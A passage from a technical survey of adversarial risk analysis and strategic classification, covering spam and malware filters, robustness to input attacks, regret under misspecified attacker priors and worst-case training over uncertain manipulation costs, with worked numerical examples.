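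Banks, Gallego and colleagues prove in *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)* (2020) that when the defender moves first, this method gives the same answer as the Bayesian leader–follower game. Each draw in step 3 corresponds to one of Harsanyi's types. When both sides move at once, the answers can differ, because the learner's forecast need not match what the attacker expects.

### A telltale word

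Suppose 40% of mail is spam, and a certain word appears in 80% of spam and 10% of legitimate mail. A spammer can remove the word before sending.

If spammers remove the word half the time, 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 60% of spam arrives without it. Spam without the word then makes up 0.4 × 0.6 = 24% of all mail, and honest mail without it makes up 0.6 × 0.9 = 54%. A message without the word is therefore spam with probability 0.24/(0.24 + 0.54) = 0.31.

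| Probability of removal | Chance of spam if the word is missing | Chance of spam if the word is present |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.13 | 0.84 |
| 0.5 | 0.31 | 0.73 |
| 1 | 0.43 | 0 |

The learner gets the probability of removal from the spammer's decision problem. Suppose a delivered message is worth 1 to the spammer. The learner assumes that removing the word loses the spammer between 0 and 1, because rewording may spoil the advertisement. It also assumes that the spammer expects removal to raise the chance of delivery by between 0.2 and 0.8. A simulated spammer with a loss of 0.3 and an expected increase of 0.6 removes the word, while one with a loss of 0.7 and an expected increase of 0.4 leaves it in. If all combinations of values in these ranges are equally likely, about half of the simulated spammers remove the word over many draws.

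The learner might instead believe that either all spammers remove the word or none do, with equal probability. The probability that a single message without the word is spam is still 0.31. Averaging the probabilities for the two cases, 0.13 and 0.43, would give 0.28, which is too low because a missing word is evidence that spammers are removing it.

### Tests on spam and malware

In *Adversarial Classification: An Adversarial Risk Analysis Approach*, Naveiro, Redondo and colleagues (2019) built such a filter on top of naive Bayes. They used the Spambase emails, recording only which of 54 words each email contained, and split the collection 100 times into a training set (75%) and a test set (25%). A simulated spammer could add one word to each spam message in the test set. The spammer gained 5 for each message delivered, lost 5 for each one blocked, and lost 0.5 for adding a word. The filter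 was not given these values, but its distributions were centred on them.

| Filter | Accuracy | Honest mail blocked | Spam missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes, no attack | 88.6% | 6.8% | 19% |
| Naive Bayes, under attack | 76.1% | 6.8% | 50% |
| With attacker model, under attack | **91.9%** | **1.9%** | **17.7%** |

(The paper prints 68% for the honest mail that naive Bayes blocked, but only 6.8% fits its accuracy figures.)

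The filter with the attacker model did better under attack than naive Bayes did without an attack. Naveiro and colleagues explain that adding a word took so little effort that spammers rarely left a message unchanged. The filter therefore rated an email that looked like undisguised spam as probably honest. The bottom row of the telltale-word table shows an extreme case of this effect. The advantage depends on spammers attacking, and the filter could miss undisguised spam that naive Bayes would catch.

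The filter also benefited from having distributions that matched the spammer's true values. In a further test, Naveiro and colleagues changed the spammer's estimate of the chance of being blocked so that it differed from what the filter assumed. When the changes were large, the filter did better than a game-theoretic version that used a single fixed estimate. When the spammer behaved as assumed, a filter with a very wide distribution did worse than the fixed-estimate version. The filter's accuracy stayed above 87% throughout.

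When the attacker added two words to each spam message, naive Bayes missed 60% of the spam in Spambase and all of it in the Enron-Spam and Ling-Spam collections. The filter with the attacker model missed 19%, 31% and 6%, respectively. On Enron-Spam, it blocked 13% of legitimate mail, which would be too much for most users, although naive Bayes blocked 28%.

In *Protecting Classifiers From Attacks* (2020), Gallego, Naveiro and colleagues extended the method to classifiers that do not model how the features are distributed. They tested it on a classifier that used 76 yes-or-no features to label each program as a trojan, adware, a virus or harmless. The classifier was right 68% of the time on clean data and 52% of the time when an attacker could change one feature of each malicious program. With the attacker model, accuracy under attack rose to 66%.

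A simpler defence treated every program one feature away from the received one as an equally likely original. It scored 52%, no better than no defence. Knowing that the attacker could change one feature did not help here without a model of which change it would want to make. But as in the spam test, the learner's distributions were centred on the attacker's true values.

### The cost of simulation

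The spam filter has to simulate the spammer's decision for every possible original of every email it receives. An email that contains 20 of the 54 words has 21 possible originals if the spammer adds at most one word, and 211 if it adds up to two. With 1,000 draws for each original, the filter simulates 21,000 or 211,000 decisions to classify one email. If the spammer could add and remove words freely, there would be 2⁵⁴ possible originals, about 18 quadrillion.

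Naveiro and colleagues reply that the learner can restrict the attacks it considers, sample the originals instead of going through them all, and run the simulations in parallel. Sampling half as many originals halved the typical computing time and lowered accuracy from 91.9% to 90.5%. Sampling a tenth as many lowered it to 84.1%, still above undefended naive Bayes.

These savings are not enough for images, which have far more features. Gallego and colleagues therefore moved the simulation to the training stage, because simulating what an attacker would do to a known original is much easier than working backwards from an altered image to all its possible originals. The classifier trains on the simulated attacks and then classifies new images as usual.

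*A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua, 2025) combines both approaches in one model. For each original input, a probability distribution describes the altered versions that might arrive. The learner can use this distribution to infer the original input during operation or to generate examples during training. Adversarial training is a standard defence that trains a classifier on the most damaging attacks it can find. It is the limiting case in which the distribution puts all its probability on one attack and the learner settles on a single set of network weights.

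The main test used handwritten digits from MNIST and an attack that adjusts each image in 50 small steps. The table shows the percentage of digits classified correctly.

| Defence | No attack | 50-step attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96 | 6 |
| Adversarial training with a one-step attack | 87 | 14 |
| The same attack plus random noise | 96 | 67 |
| Mixture of several attacks | **97** | 70 |
| Attacks generated by a second network | 96 | 60 |
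| Inferring the original during operation | 89 | **81** |

Adding random noise to the training attack raised accuracy under attack from 14% to 67%. This gain is partly due to a weak baseline, because adversarial training normally uses attacks with many steps. The mixture also included the kind of attack used in the test. The second network is a better test of preparing for an unknown attacker, because its training did not assume any particular attack method.

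Inferring the original gave the best protection against this attack but lowered accuracy on clean digits. It also requires the learner to keep the whole training set and to compute how likely each attack is, which is often impossible for realistic attacks. Arce and colleagues list making the method practical as future work.

The training methods also worked for regression. On a set of wine ratings, the 50-step attack raised the typical error of an undefended network from 0.75 to 15.19. A network trained against attacks from a second network had an error of 0.79 without an attack and 0.90 with one.

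The 2025 model needs less computation for simulation partly because it drops much of the attacker's decision problem. Its distributions cover attack methods and their strength, while those in the spam filter model covered the attacker's gains, costs and beliefs. The learner has less to specify, but the model no longer distinguishes a fraudster seeking money from a vandal trying to cause errors.

### Beliefs about beliefs

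To forecast an attack, the learner needs to know how likely the attacker thinks the filter is to block each message. Without a shared prior, this leads to the infinite regress of beliefs about beliefs that Harsanyi avoided.

In the telltale-word example, suppose that misses and false alarms are equally bad, and that a spammer always gains more from a delivery than they lose by removing the word. A learner who ignores the attacker blocks mail with the word. A spammer who expects this removes the word. A learner who expects the removal lets everything through, because mail with the word is now always honest and mail without it is spam only 43% of the time. A spammer who expects everything to get through leaves the word in, and a learner who expects the word to stay blocks mail with the word again.

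The learner's decision therefore depends on where it stops. An equilibrium needs no stopping point. In the equilibrium of this example, spammers remove the word 81% of the time, so mail that contains it is equally likely to be spam or honest. The learner blocks that mail just often enough that spammers gain nothing by switching between keeping the word and removing it.

Banks and colleagues suggest stopping at the level where the learner has no more information to draw on, and using a distribution there that favours no outcome. They also cite experiments in which people rarely reasoned more than two levels deep. The spam filter stopped early and centred the spammer's estimate of being blocked on its own probability that the message was spam, with some spread. The spread makes the forecast less abrupt, because some simulated spammers remove the word and others do not, but it does not help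 the learner choose the right level.

A learner unsure how the attacker reasons can average over several possibilities. Banks and colleagues give the example of an opponent who is equally likely to seek an equilibrium, to act without a strategy, or to reason one level deep. *Adversarial Graph Traversal* (2026) applies a prior over opponent types to a convoy choosing a route through a city during an insurgency. In its simulations, a convoy that models its opponent has an advantage.

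### Finding the distributions

The learner also has to specify the functions in the model. An ordinary game has four: each side's utilities, and each side's probabilities for the outcomes of their choices. Banks and colleagues count five for a learner who expects the attacker to reason one level deep, and seven if the learner expects one more level. Several of these are distributions over functions that the learner can't observe. Banks and colleagues concede that every version of the method takes significant effort.

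A game with known payoffs requires the attacker's utilities and treats a guess about them as fact, which hides the uncertainty. A learner could instead guess the probability of each attack directly, as some statisticians recommended in the 1980s, but Banks and colleagues point to evidence that breaking the question into the attacker's goals, costs and beliefs gives better forecasts. In the spam filter, most of the distributions needed only a best guess and a measure of how uncertain it was.

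### What the learner gives up

A filter built with adversarial risk analysis, unlike an equilibrium filter, is a best response only to the learner's own forecast, so the learner has no guarantee against an attacker who reasons differently from the model. Banks and colleagues accept that a wrong model of the opponent will probably produce a disappointing result.

For example, a learner who forecasts that spammers will remove the telltale word 90% of the time lets all mail through. If the spammers never think of removing it, the learner misclassifies 40% of mail, whereas blocking every message with the word would have misclassified 14%.

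If the forecast gives every possible attack some probability, the learner still has the weaker guarantee that no other choice would do at least as well as its own against every attack and better against at least one. This doesn't prevent the 40% error, because letting everything through is the best choice when every spammer removes the word.

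## What a wrong prior costs

A prior is misspecified if it differs from the true frequencies of the attacker types or leaves some types out. The Spambase experiment could not measure the harm from a misspecified prior, because its simulated attackers were drawn from the learner's own prior.

A learner can give the right types the wrong probabilities, omit a type, or get a type's payoffs slightly wrong. The regression game with one feature shows the effect of each error. Half of the data arrive untouched (*c* = 0), and the other half come from an attacker with *c* = 4, who pulls the prediction from the true value of 1 towards 0. Suppose the learner commits to a weight first and both attacker types see it. The table gives the weight the learner chooses under each belief and the average loss against the true 50/50 mix.

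| What the learner believes | Weight | Average loss | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| The truth | 0.76 | **0.383** | 0 |
| Only 10% of the data come from the attacker with *c* = 4 | 0.89 | 0.395 | 0.011 |
| No data come from the attacker with *c* = 4 | 0.91 | 0.398 | 0.015 |
| All data come from the attacker with *c* = 4 | 0.45 | 0.454 | 0.071 |
| The attacker has *c* = 5 instead of 4 | 0.75 | 0.383 | below 0.0001 |

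A learner that assumes there is no attacker adds little to its loss here, because the attacker does most of its damage whatever weight the learner picks. A learner that expects tampering every time adds almost five times as much, because it lowers its weight to 0.45 to discourage tampering and then predicts 0.45 instead of 1 for the half of the data that is unaltered.

### A bound on the regret

When the learner commits first, a short argument gives a bound on the extra loss from a wrong prior. Let *p* be the true distribution of attacker types and *q* the learner's prior. Let ℓ(w, t) be the learner's loss when it commits to *w* and an attacker of type *t* best-responds. The learner picks *w_q*, which minimises the average loss under *q*, whereas *w_p* minimises it under *p*.

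The bound uses the total variation distance, TV(p, q), which is half the sum of |p(t) − q(t)| over all types. It equals the largest difference between the probabilities that *p* and *q* give to any group of types. For a true mix of 50/50 and a prior of 90/10, it is 0.4.

Let D(t) = ℓ(w_q, t) − ℓ(w_p, t) be the extra loss against type *t* from using *w_q*. The regret is the average of D under the true distribution:

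regret = Σ p(t) D(t) = Σ q(t) D(t) + Σ (p(t) − q(t)) D(t).

1. The sum weighted by q(t) is at most zero, because *w_q* is the best choice under *q*.
2. In the remaining sum, the positive differences p(t) − q(t) add up to TV(p, q), and so do the negative ones in absolute value. The sum is therefore at most TV(p, q) times the gap between the largest and smallest values of D.
3. If every loss lies in an interval of length M, then D lies between −M and M, and the gap is at most 2M.

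Together these steps give

regret ≤ 2M · TV(p, q).

The argument works because the prior doesn't affect what the attackers do. *Is Learning Effective in Dynamic Strategic Interactions?* (2025) defines the leader's problem so that each type's best response depends only on the leader's strategy, and the prior only sets how much weight each type gets in the leader's average.

No constant smaller than 2 would work for every game. Suppose filter 1 loses M against type A and nothing against type B, while filter 2 does the reverse. A learner who believes that slightly less than half of attackers are of type A picks filter 1. If the true share is 70%, filter 1 loses 0.7M on average and filter 2 loses 0.3M. The regret is 0.4M, which is about 2M times the distance of 0.2 between the believed and true shares.

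In most games the bound is far larger than the actual regret. With weights between 0 and 1, the loss in the one-feature game lies between 0.09 and 1, so M is 0.91. For the learner who believes in 10% tampering, the bound is 2 × 0.91 × 0.4 = 0.73, while the actual regret is 0.011. Step 2 gives a better estimate of 0.029. Using a weight of 0.89 instead of 0.76 lowers the loss on untouched data by 0.025 and raises it on tampered data by 0.048. These changes differ by 0.073, and 0.073 × 0.4 = 0.029.

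*Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning* (Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues, 2021) proves a similar bound for a learner who acts repeatedly and learns from the results. Its main example is Thompson sampling, which draws one possible environment at random from the learner's current beliefs and takes the action that would be best in it. Over *H* rounds, a wrong prior lowers this learner's expected total reward by at most 2H² · TV · B, where B is the largest possible gap between the average rewards of two actions.

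With a single round, the bound from Simchowitz and colleagues has the same form as the one above. Over H rounds, the learner can't lose more than HB in total, so the bound is uninformative once the distance exceeds 1/(2H), which is 5% for ten rounds. They also show that, for the least favourable priors, no bound can be better by more than a constant factor.

### Types that the prior leaves out

The bound also holds when the learner leaves out a type. If 2% of attackers belong to the omitted type, and the prior gives the other types the right relative proportions, the distance is 2% and the regret is at most 0.04M.

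But M must include the losses that the missing type can inflict. If the learner's loss is measured in errors, M is 1 whatever the attackers do. If it is measured in money, M may be much larger than the prior suggests, because the prior leaves out this type and what it could steal.

A learner can correct wrong prior weights from experience more easily than it can discover a type missing from the prior. If half of all attacks come from one type, a learner who can identify the types behind 100 past attacks will typically estimate that share to within about five percentage points. But under Bayes' rule, a type with a prior probability of zero stays at zero whatever the evidence.

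Simchowitz and colleagues describe the usual remedy as leaving a "grain of truth" in the prior, meaning a small probability on the true environment. Over a long series of decisions that is enough, because the evidence eventually outweighs the prior. They point out that it guarantees little over a short series. A news site, for example, may make only a few recommendations before a new visitor leaves. A bank that loses its money in the first fraud also has too little evidence to correct its prior in time.

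A learner can also start without a list of types. *Learning in Bayesian Stackelberg Games With Unknown Follower's Types* (Bollini, Bacchiocchi and colleagues, 2026) studies a leader who faces a new follower in every round and doesn't know the followers' possible payoffs or how common each type is. If the leader sees only the followers' actions, no method can guarantee that its average regret per round shrinks to zero. If it also learns each follower's type after the round, the leader can keep its total regret over *T* rounds to roughly √T, so the average shrinks to zero. Actions alone give the leader less information because different types can respond to the same commitment in the same way.

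### When a small change in the prior changes the rule

In the one-feature game, the best weight moves smoothly as the prior changes. In the two-message game, the best filter jumps.

In that game, type A gains 10 from a blatant message that passes and 4 from a discreet one, while type B prefers discreet messages. Let *a* be the probability that an attacker is of type A. Lowering the cap on type A's gain by 1 reduces the defender's loss from attacks by 0.1*a* but increases the loss from false alarms by 0.027, so it is worthwhile only if *a* is above 0.27.

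The defender's payoff is linear between the corners, so the defender either leaves the cap at 10 or lowers it all the way to 4. The defender flags nothing when *a* is below 0.27 and flags 60% of blatant messages when *a* is above 0.27, however far above.

| True share of type A | Payoff from flagging nothing | Payoff from flagging 60% of blatant messages | Cost of choosing the wrong one |
|---|---|---|---|
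| 10% | **−0.640** | −0.742 | 0.102 |
| 26% | **−0.704** | −0.710 | 0.006 |
| 50% | −0.800 | **−0.662** | 0.138 |
| 90% | −0.960 | **−0.582** | 0.378 |

A defender who believes that type A makes up 20% of attackers when the true share is 50% flags nothing and loses 0.138 per message. A defender who leaves type A out of the prior also flags nothing and loses the same amount. A defender who believes the share is 30% when it is 90% loses nothing, even though this prior is off by 60 percentage points rather than 30.

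The sudden change in the rule does little harm near the threshold, because the two filters are equally good at the threshold. If the true share is 26% and the defender believes it is 28%, the defender flags 60% of blatant messages when it should flag none, but loses only 0.006.

For the defender who puts the probability of type A at 20% instead of 50%, step 2 of the argument is nearly exact. Compared with the correct filter, flagging nothing gives a loss that is 0.438 higher against type A and 0.162 lower against type B. These two differences are 0.6 apart and the distance between the priors is 0.3, so the regret can be at most 0.18. The actual regret is 0.138.

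### Why the argument fails in simultaneous play

When both sides move at once, attackers respond to the filter they expect, which depends on the prior. Changing the prior therefore changes the attackers' data as well as the weights in the learner's average. *Existence and Uniqueness Theorem of Continuous and Monotone Bayesian Nash Equilibrium* (2025) makes this point about competing firms. News about market conditions can alter firms' beliefs about their rivals' costs, and therefore equilibrium prices, before the change shows up in past data.

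Step 1 of the argument therefore fails. The equilibrium filter for *q* is the best choice against the data that attackers send in the equilibrium for *q*. The argument would have to compare it with another filter facing different data, and equilibrium doesn't guarantee which of the two does better.

In the one-feature game, the same wrong prior can lower or raise the learner's loss, depending on whether the attacker shares it. With the correct prior, the simultaneous equilibrium has a weight of 0.97 and a loss of 0.412. If both sides wrongly believe that only 10% of the data come from the attacker with *c* = 4, the equilibrium weight is 0.92 and the learner's true loss is 0.400. The loss falls because a lower weight gives the attacker less reason to tamper. If only the learner makes this mistake and the attacker prepares for a weight of 0.97, the learner's loss is 0.414.

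No bound based only on the distance between priors can hold for every simultaneous game. In the email example with three equilibria, both sides had correct information, so the distance was zero, but they could still do badly by preparing for different equilibria.

A small error in a prior can still be harmless in a particular game. *Hypothesis Testing under Subjective Priors and Costs as a Signaling Game* (2019) studies a transmitter that signals to a receiver, which must decide which of two hypotheses is true. The Nash equilibrium is robust to small differences between the two sides' priors and costs. The bound also holds in the two-message game whatever the order of moves, because the defender's equilibrium strategy in that game is the same as the strategy it would commit to.

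### Training for one slightly wrong cost

The bound is least useful for a learner who knows which attacker types exist but has slightly misjudged what an attack costs them. In *One-Shot Strategic Classification Under Unknown Costs*, Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld (2024) examined this error for a learner who must choose one classifier and can't correct it later. Like Geary and Gouk, they study applicants for things such as loans, all of whom want to be accepted whether or not they are qualified. Applicants change their features only if doing so turns a rejection into an acceptance and costs less than the acceptance is worth.

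A cost matrix Σ sets the penalty for changing the data in each direction, which limits how far an applicant can move. The learner picks one matrix and trains the best classifier for it.

Theorem 3.1 says that any error in the matrix can be disastrous for some population of applicants. Take any two different cost matrices, c₁ and c₂, and any number ε from 0 to ½. There is a population for which each cost has a classifier that makes no errors. But every classifier that is perfect under c₁ has an error rate of ε under c₂, and every classifier that is perfect under c₂ has an error rate of 1 − ε under c₁. (The printed theorem has c₂ in the last place too, but the proof shows that it should be c₁.)

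Suppose a lender accepts every applicant whose score is above a threshold. Qualified applicants start with a score of 0.03 and unqualified ones with −0.03. If applicants can raise their scores by up to 1, a threshold of 1 separates them perfectly, since qualified applicants can reach 1.03 and unqualified ones only 0.97. If they can raise their scores by only 0.9, the right threshold is 0.9.

- A lender who expects 1 when the truth is 0.9 rejects everyone, because even qualified applicants can reach only 0.93. Its error rate is the share of qualified applicants, which is ε in the theorem.
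- A lender who expects 0.9 when the truth is 1 accepts everyone, because even unqualified applicants can reach 0.97. Its error rate is the share of unqualified applicants, 1 − ε.

The example depends on the two groups being only 0.06 apart, which is less than the lender's error of 0.1. If the groups started at 0.25 and −0.25, a threshold of 1 would separate them perfectly in both cases. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld construct the population after fixing the two costs, so the theorem rules out a guarantee for all populations but does not show that a typical population is this fragile.

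### Two overlapping groups

Theorem 3.2 covers a more ordinary population, in which qualified and unqualified applicants are equally common and each group's data follow a normal distribution with the same spread in every direction. Without gaming, the best boundary lies halfway between the two group centres. With gaming, the learner moves the boundary by the distance it expects applicants to move. Gaming doesn't raise the error rate if that distance is correct, but a wrong distance makes the boundary too strict or too lenient.

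Let *m* be the distance from each group's centre to the halfway point, and *e* the error in the distance that the learner expects applicants to move, both in standard deviations. Write Φ(z) for the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The additional error rate is

Φ(m) − ½ [Φ(m − e) + Φ(m + e)].

For *m* = 2 and *e* = 1, this is 0.977 − ½ (0.841 + 0.999) = 0.057. The next table gives more values for *m* = 2, where a learner who knows the cost misclassifies 2.3% of applicants.

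| Error in the expected distance (standard deviations) | Additional error rate | Total error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0005 | 2.3% |
| 0.5 | 0.014 | 3.7% |
| 1 | 0.06 | 8% |
| 2 | 0.23 | 25% |
| 3 | 0.40 | 42% |

An error of 2 puts the boundary at the centre of one group, so the learner misclassifies half of that group, or a quarter of all applicants. An error of 3 puts most of the group on the wrong side. Small errors do very little harm, because fewer mistakes in one group nearly balance the few extra mistakes in the other.

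The damage therefore grows gradually with the error in distance, but a small error in the cost can cause a large error in distance. In the simplest version of the model, an applicant can move a distance proportional to 1/√s in a given direction, where *s* is the cost of moving in that direction. Suppose an applicant can move one standard deviation when *s* is 1. If the learner guesses 0.997 instead of 1, it overestimates the distance by 0.0015 standard deviations. If the true cost is 0.01 and the learner guesses 0.007, it expects a move of about 12 standard deviations instead of 10. Both guesses are wrong by 0.003, but with *m* = 2 the second adds 22 percentage points to the error rate.

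Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld show that the error from a wrong cost estimate can grow with the number of features. In some of their examples, the learner underestimates every entry of the cost matrix by the same small percentage, and the additional error rate climbs towards one half as features are added. The additional error is largest when some features are very easy to change.

### Why the bound does not help with nearby costs

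These results are consistent with the bound. Total variation distance measures only how much probability two distributions place on different types, not how similar those types are. If the learner is certain of one cost and the true cost is another, the distance is 1, its maximum, however close the two costs are. The bound is then 2M, although the learner can never lose more than M by choosing the wrong filter.

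A different bound depends on how close the assumed cost is to the true one. Suppose that, for every fixed filter, changing a type's cost by δ changes the learner's loss by at most Kδ. Then, by the same argument, a learner who is wrong about the cost by δ has a regret of at most 2Kδ. The one-feature game meets this condition because a small change in the attacker's cost leads to only a small change in how it adjusts the data. That is why mistaking *c* = 4 for 5 was almost harmless.

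The lender's applicants either raise their scores enough to be accepted or don't raise them at all. With a threshold of 1, a qualified applicant who has a score of 0.03 and can raise it by at most 0.96 doesn't move, because they would still be rejected. One who can raise it by 0.98 moves and is accepted. The lender's loss on that applicant jumps at the boundary, so no finite K works. In the example for Theorem 3.1, all qualified applicants have the same score and switch together. In the normal population their scores vary, so a small change in how far applicants can raise their scores affects only those near the boundary.

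Attackers who choose between targets also switch abruptly, as type A did in the two-target game when its payoff changed slightly.

### Why a pessimistic guess is not safe

A cautious learner might deliberately underestimate the attacker's cost of altering data. It would then expect larger changes than occur, which might seem to protect it against any real attacker.

Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld point out that this overlooks qualified applicants, whose changes help the learner. A lender who overestimates how far applicants can move sets the threshold so high that many qualified applicants can't reach it.

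In the normal population with *m* = 2, overestimating the distance by two standard deviations leads the lender to reject half of the qualified applicants. It accepts almost no unqualified ones, but its total error rate is still 25%. Underestimating the distance by the same amount produces the same error rate, but almost all the mistakes are then unqualified applicants the lender accepts.

Pessimism can also be harmful when only attackers alter their data. In the two-message game, a defender who assumes that every attacker is of type A, when all are of type B, loses 0.162 per message to false alarms and prevents no other losses. In the one-feature game, assuming that all data come from the attacker with *c* = 4 did more harm than ignoring the attacker.

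Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld's remedy is to specify a set of plausible costs and train the classifier for the worst of them. This differs from guessing a single pessimistic cost because the most damaging cost depends on the classifier. A strict classifier does worst when the cost of moving is high, and a lenient one does worst when it is low.

### Priors that go out of date

A prior that was once accurate becomes wrong when attacks get easier, and recent tests of AI models show how quickly this can happen. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, reports on a simulated company network built as the institute's hardest test of hacking ability. The network had strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, broke into it without human help in every completed run, while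 the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. No model had completed even the institute's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network until April.

The newer of the two successful models was also much cheaper to use. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra took a median of 42.6 hours and $429 to break in, and GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and $168. An attacker who expected to gain $300 from such a network would have a reason to attack with GPT-6.2 Astra but not with GPT-6 Astra.

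The figures leave out part of the cost of a real attack. The institute switched off the models' safeguards, no defenders were active, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. A criminal would also have to avoid arrest and turn the stolen access into money. But a defender who estimated attackers' costs from incidents that predate these models would have based its prior on people who needed far more time or skill.

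Cheaper attacks can cause all three kinds of error by lowering the costs of existing types, making some types more common, and bringing in attackers who previously couldn't attack. If cheaper tools raised type A's share in the two-message game from 20% to 50%, a defender that kept its old prior would lose the 0.138 per message calculated above.

The learner's own decisions can also make its prior outdated. *Robust Strategic Classification under Decision-Dependent Cost Uncertainty* (Alhanouti, Bayraksan and Naghizadeh, 2026) gives the example of American colleges that stopped requiring admission tests during the COVID-19 pandemic. Demand and prices for test preparation fell, and applicants spent more on essay coaching and extracurricular activities. If a college later brought the tests back, applicants' costs would differ from those it had observed.

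The regret bound does not cover this case because it compares all filters under the same true distribution of types. Alhanouti and colleagues model the problem in two stages, where this year's classifier determines the set of costs applicants might face next year. In their simulations, partly based on college admissions data, a learner that accounted for this effect did slightly worse in the first stage but had a lower total loss. Part of the gain came from a first classifier that made later gaming harder.

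## Training a classifier for the worst attacker in a set

A learner that doesn't trust any prior can replace it with an uncertainty set of possible attacker costs. As before, let ℓ(w, c) be the learner's loss when it commits to *w* and an attacker with parameter *c* makes its best response. If C is the set, the learner solves

minimise over *w*: max over *c* in C of ℓ(w, c).

In the regression game with one feature, suppose the learner knows only that *c* lies between 0 and 4. The attacker with *c* = 4 does the most harm at any weight between 0 and 1. To minimize its worst-case loss, the learner commits to a weight of 0.45, which is the best choice against that attacker, and never loses more than 0.585. A learner that gives *c* = 0 and *c* = 4 equal probability commits to 0.76 and can lose 0.650.

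### Equilibrium without a prior

Aghassi and Bertsimas defined a counterpart for simultaneous play in 2006, the robust-optimisation equilibrium. Each player knows only that the payoffs lie in some set, and picks the strategy with the best guaranteed payoff given what the others do. For a learner facing an attacker who knows its own *c*, the conditions are:

- *w\** minimises the largest value of L(w, d\*(c)) over all *c* in C;
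- for every *c* in C, d\*(c) minimises K(w\*, d; c).

The second condition is the same as in a Bayesian equilibrium. In the first, a maximum replaces the average over the prior.

*Insights on the Theory of Robust Games* (2020) describes a stricter alternative, the ex-post equilibrium, in which the strategies must form a Nash equilibrium whatever the true payoffs are. The one-feature game has no such equilibrium, because the learner would use a weight of 0.91 on untouched data but 1.21 if it were certain of facing *c* = 4.

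The next table compares the prior with the set under both orders of play. Attackers respond to the weight in use, and the average gives *c* = 0 and *c* = 4 equal probability.

| How the learner chose its weight | Weight | Loss if *c* = 0 | Loss if *c* = 4 | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Committing first, with the prior | 0.76 | 0.116 | 0.650 | **0.383** |
| Committing first, worst case | 0.45 | 0.324 | **0.585** | 0.454 |
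| Simultaneous, with the prior | 0.97 | **0.095** | 0.729 | 0.412 |
| Simultaneous, worst case | 1.21 | 0.188 | 0.823 | 0.506 |

Training for the worst attacker lowers the learner's weight when the learner commits first. When the learner and attacker move at the same time, the learner instead raises its weight to compensate for heavier tampering, and it ends up losing more to the worst attacker than the learner with a prior does. Its guarantee covers only the data that attackers send in the equilibrium of this simultaneous game.

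*Strategic Feature Selection* (2026) also finds that small weights can protect a learner that is uncertain about the cost matrix. If the learner instead estimates how much manipulation will inflate its predictions and subtracts that amount, any error in the estimate carries over into the corrected predictions. In one of the paper's examples, shrinking the weights gives a smaller worst-case error because manipulation then changes the predictions less.

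### The largest score change an applicant can afford

Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld turn the worst-case rule into a training method for classifiers with many features. As before, the learner commits first, and the applicants it classifies may be honest.

How hard it is for an applicant to move from *x* to *x′* depends on a scaled distance. In the Euclidean version, this distance is √(Σ sᵢ(x′ᵢ − xᵢ)²), where a higher *sᵢ* makes feature *i* harder to change. The learner knows *r*, the largest scaled distance an applicant would move to be accepted, but knows only a lower and an upper limit for each *sᵢ*.

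The learner accepts anyone whose score *w·x* is at least zero, with a constant term included in the score. The most an applicant can add to the score is

k = r √(Σ wᵢ²/sᵢ).

The square root is the dual norm of *w*, which measures how sensitive the score is to the changes that applicants can make. A feature adds a lot to *k* if it has a large weight and is easy to change. For example, suppose *r* = 1, the weights are 3 and 4, and *s₁* = 1. If *s₂* is 4, an applicant can add √(9 + 4) ≈ 3.6 to the score. If *s₂* is 1, the applicant can add √(9 + 16) = 5.

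Because applicants switch abruptly between moving and staying put, the error rate is hard to optimise directly. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld use a smoother substitute, the strategic hinge loss:

max{0, 1 − y(w·x + k)},

where *y* is +1 for a qualified applicant and −1 for an unqualified one. Without *k*, this is the ordinary hinge loss of a support vector machine. Adding *k* treats everyone as if they had raised their score as far as they could afford. That raises the loss on unqualified applicants and lowers it on qualified ones, whose moves correct the learner's mistakes. The average strategic hinge loss is never below the true error rate, so a bound on it also bounds the error.

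### Finding the most damaging cost

For a fixed classifier, the learner has to find the costs in the set that maximise the average loss. With 100 features there are 100 unknown costs, but they affect the loss only through *k*. The learner can therefore search over *k* alone, between its values at the highest and lowest costs.

As *k* grows, each applicant's loss changes linearly except at one kink, where it reaches or leaves zero. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld's procedure sorts the kinks and checks the average loss at each one, which takes time of order nd + n log n for *n* applicants and *d* features.

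Each applicant's loss is a convex function of *k*, so the average loss is convex too, and a convex function on an interval is largest at one of the ends. The learner therefore only has to compare two cases, one where every feature is as hard to change as the set allows and one where every feature is as easy to change as it allows. Which case is worse depends on how strict the classifier is.

### The penalty that makes the problem convex

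The learner also has to find the best *w*, and the strategic hinge loss is not convex in *w*. The trouble comes from qualified applicants, for whom the loss contains −k. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld add a penalty λk to the average loss. If *q* is the share of applicants who are qualified, spreading the penalty over them gives each a loss of

max{0, 1 − w·x − k} + (λ/q)k = max{(λ/q)k, 1 − w·x + (λ/q − 1)k}.

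Since *k* is convex in *w*, both terms on the right are convex when λ is at least *q*, and so is their maximum. An ordinary penalty on the length of *w* would need a much larger coefficient, because the coefficient must scale with 1/√s for the feature with the smallest *s*. If that *s* is 0.01, the coefficient would have to be at least ten times as large.

But the penalty also makes it unnecessary to search over costs. Raising *k* by 1 lowers the average loss on qualified applicants by at most *q* and raises the penalty by λ, which is at least *q*. The total therefore never falls as *k* grows, so the lowest costs in the set are always among the most damaging. The convex version amounts to training for a single cost, with every feature as easy to change as the set allows.

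This is close to the deliberately pessimistic guess that Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld warn against. When λ = q, a qualified applicant's loss becomes max{k, 1 − w·x}, so the applicant's ability to move no longer lowers the loss. The bound on the error still holds for every cost in the set, but it can be much looser than without the penalty. To benefit from helpful moves, a learner could use a smaller λ and compare the two extreme costs at each step, but it might stop at a local minimum.

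### When all manipulation is hostile

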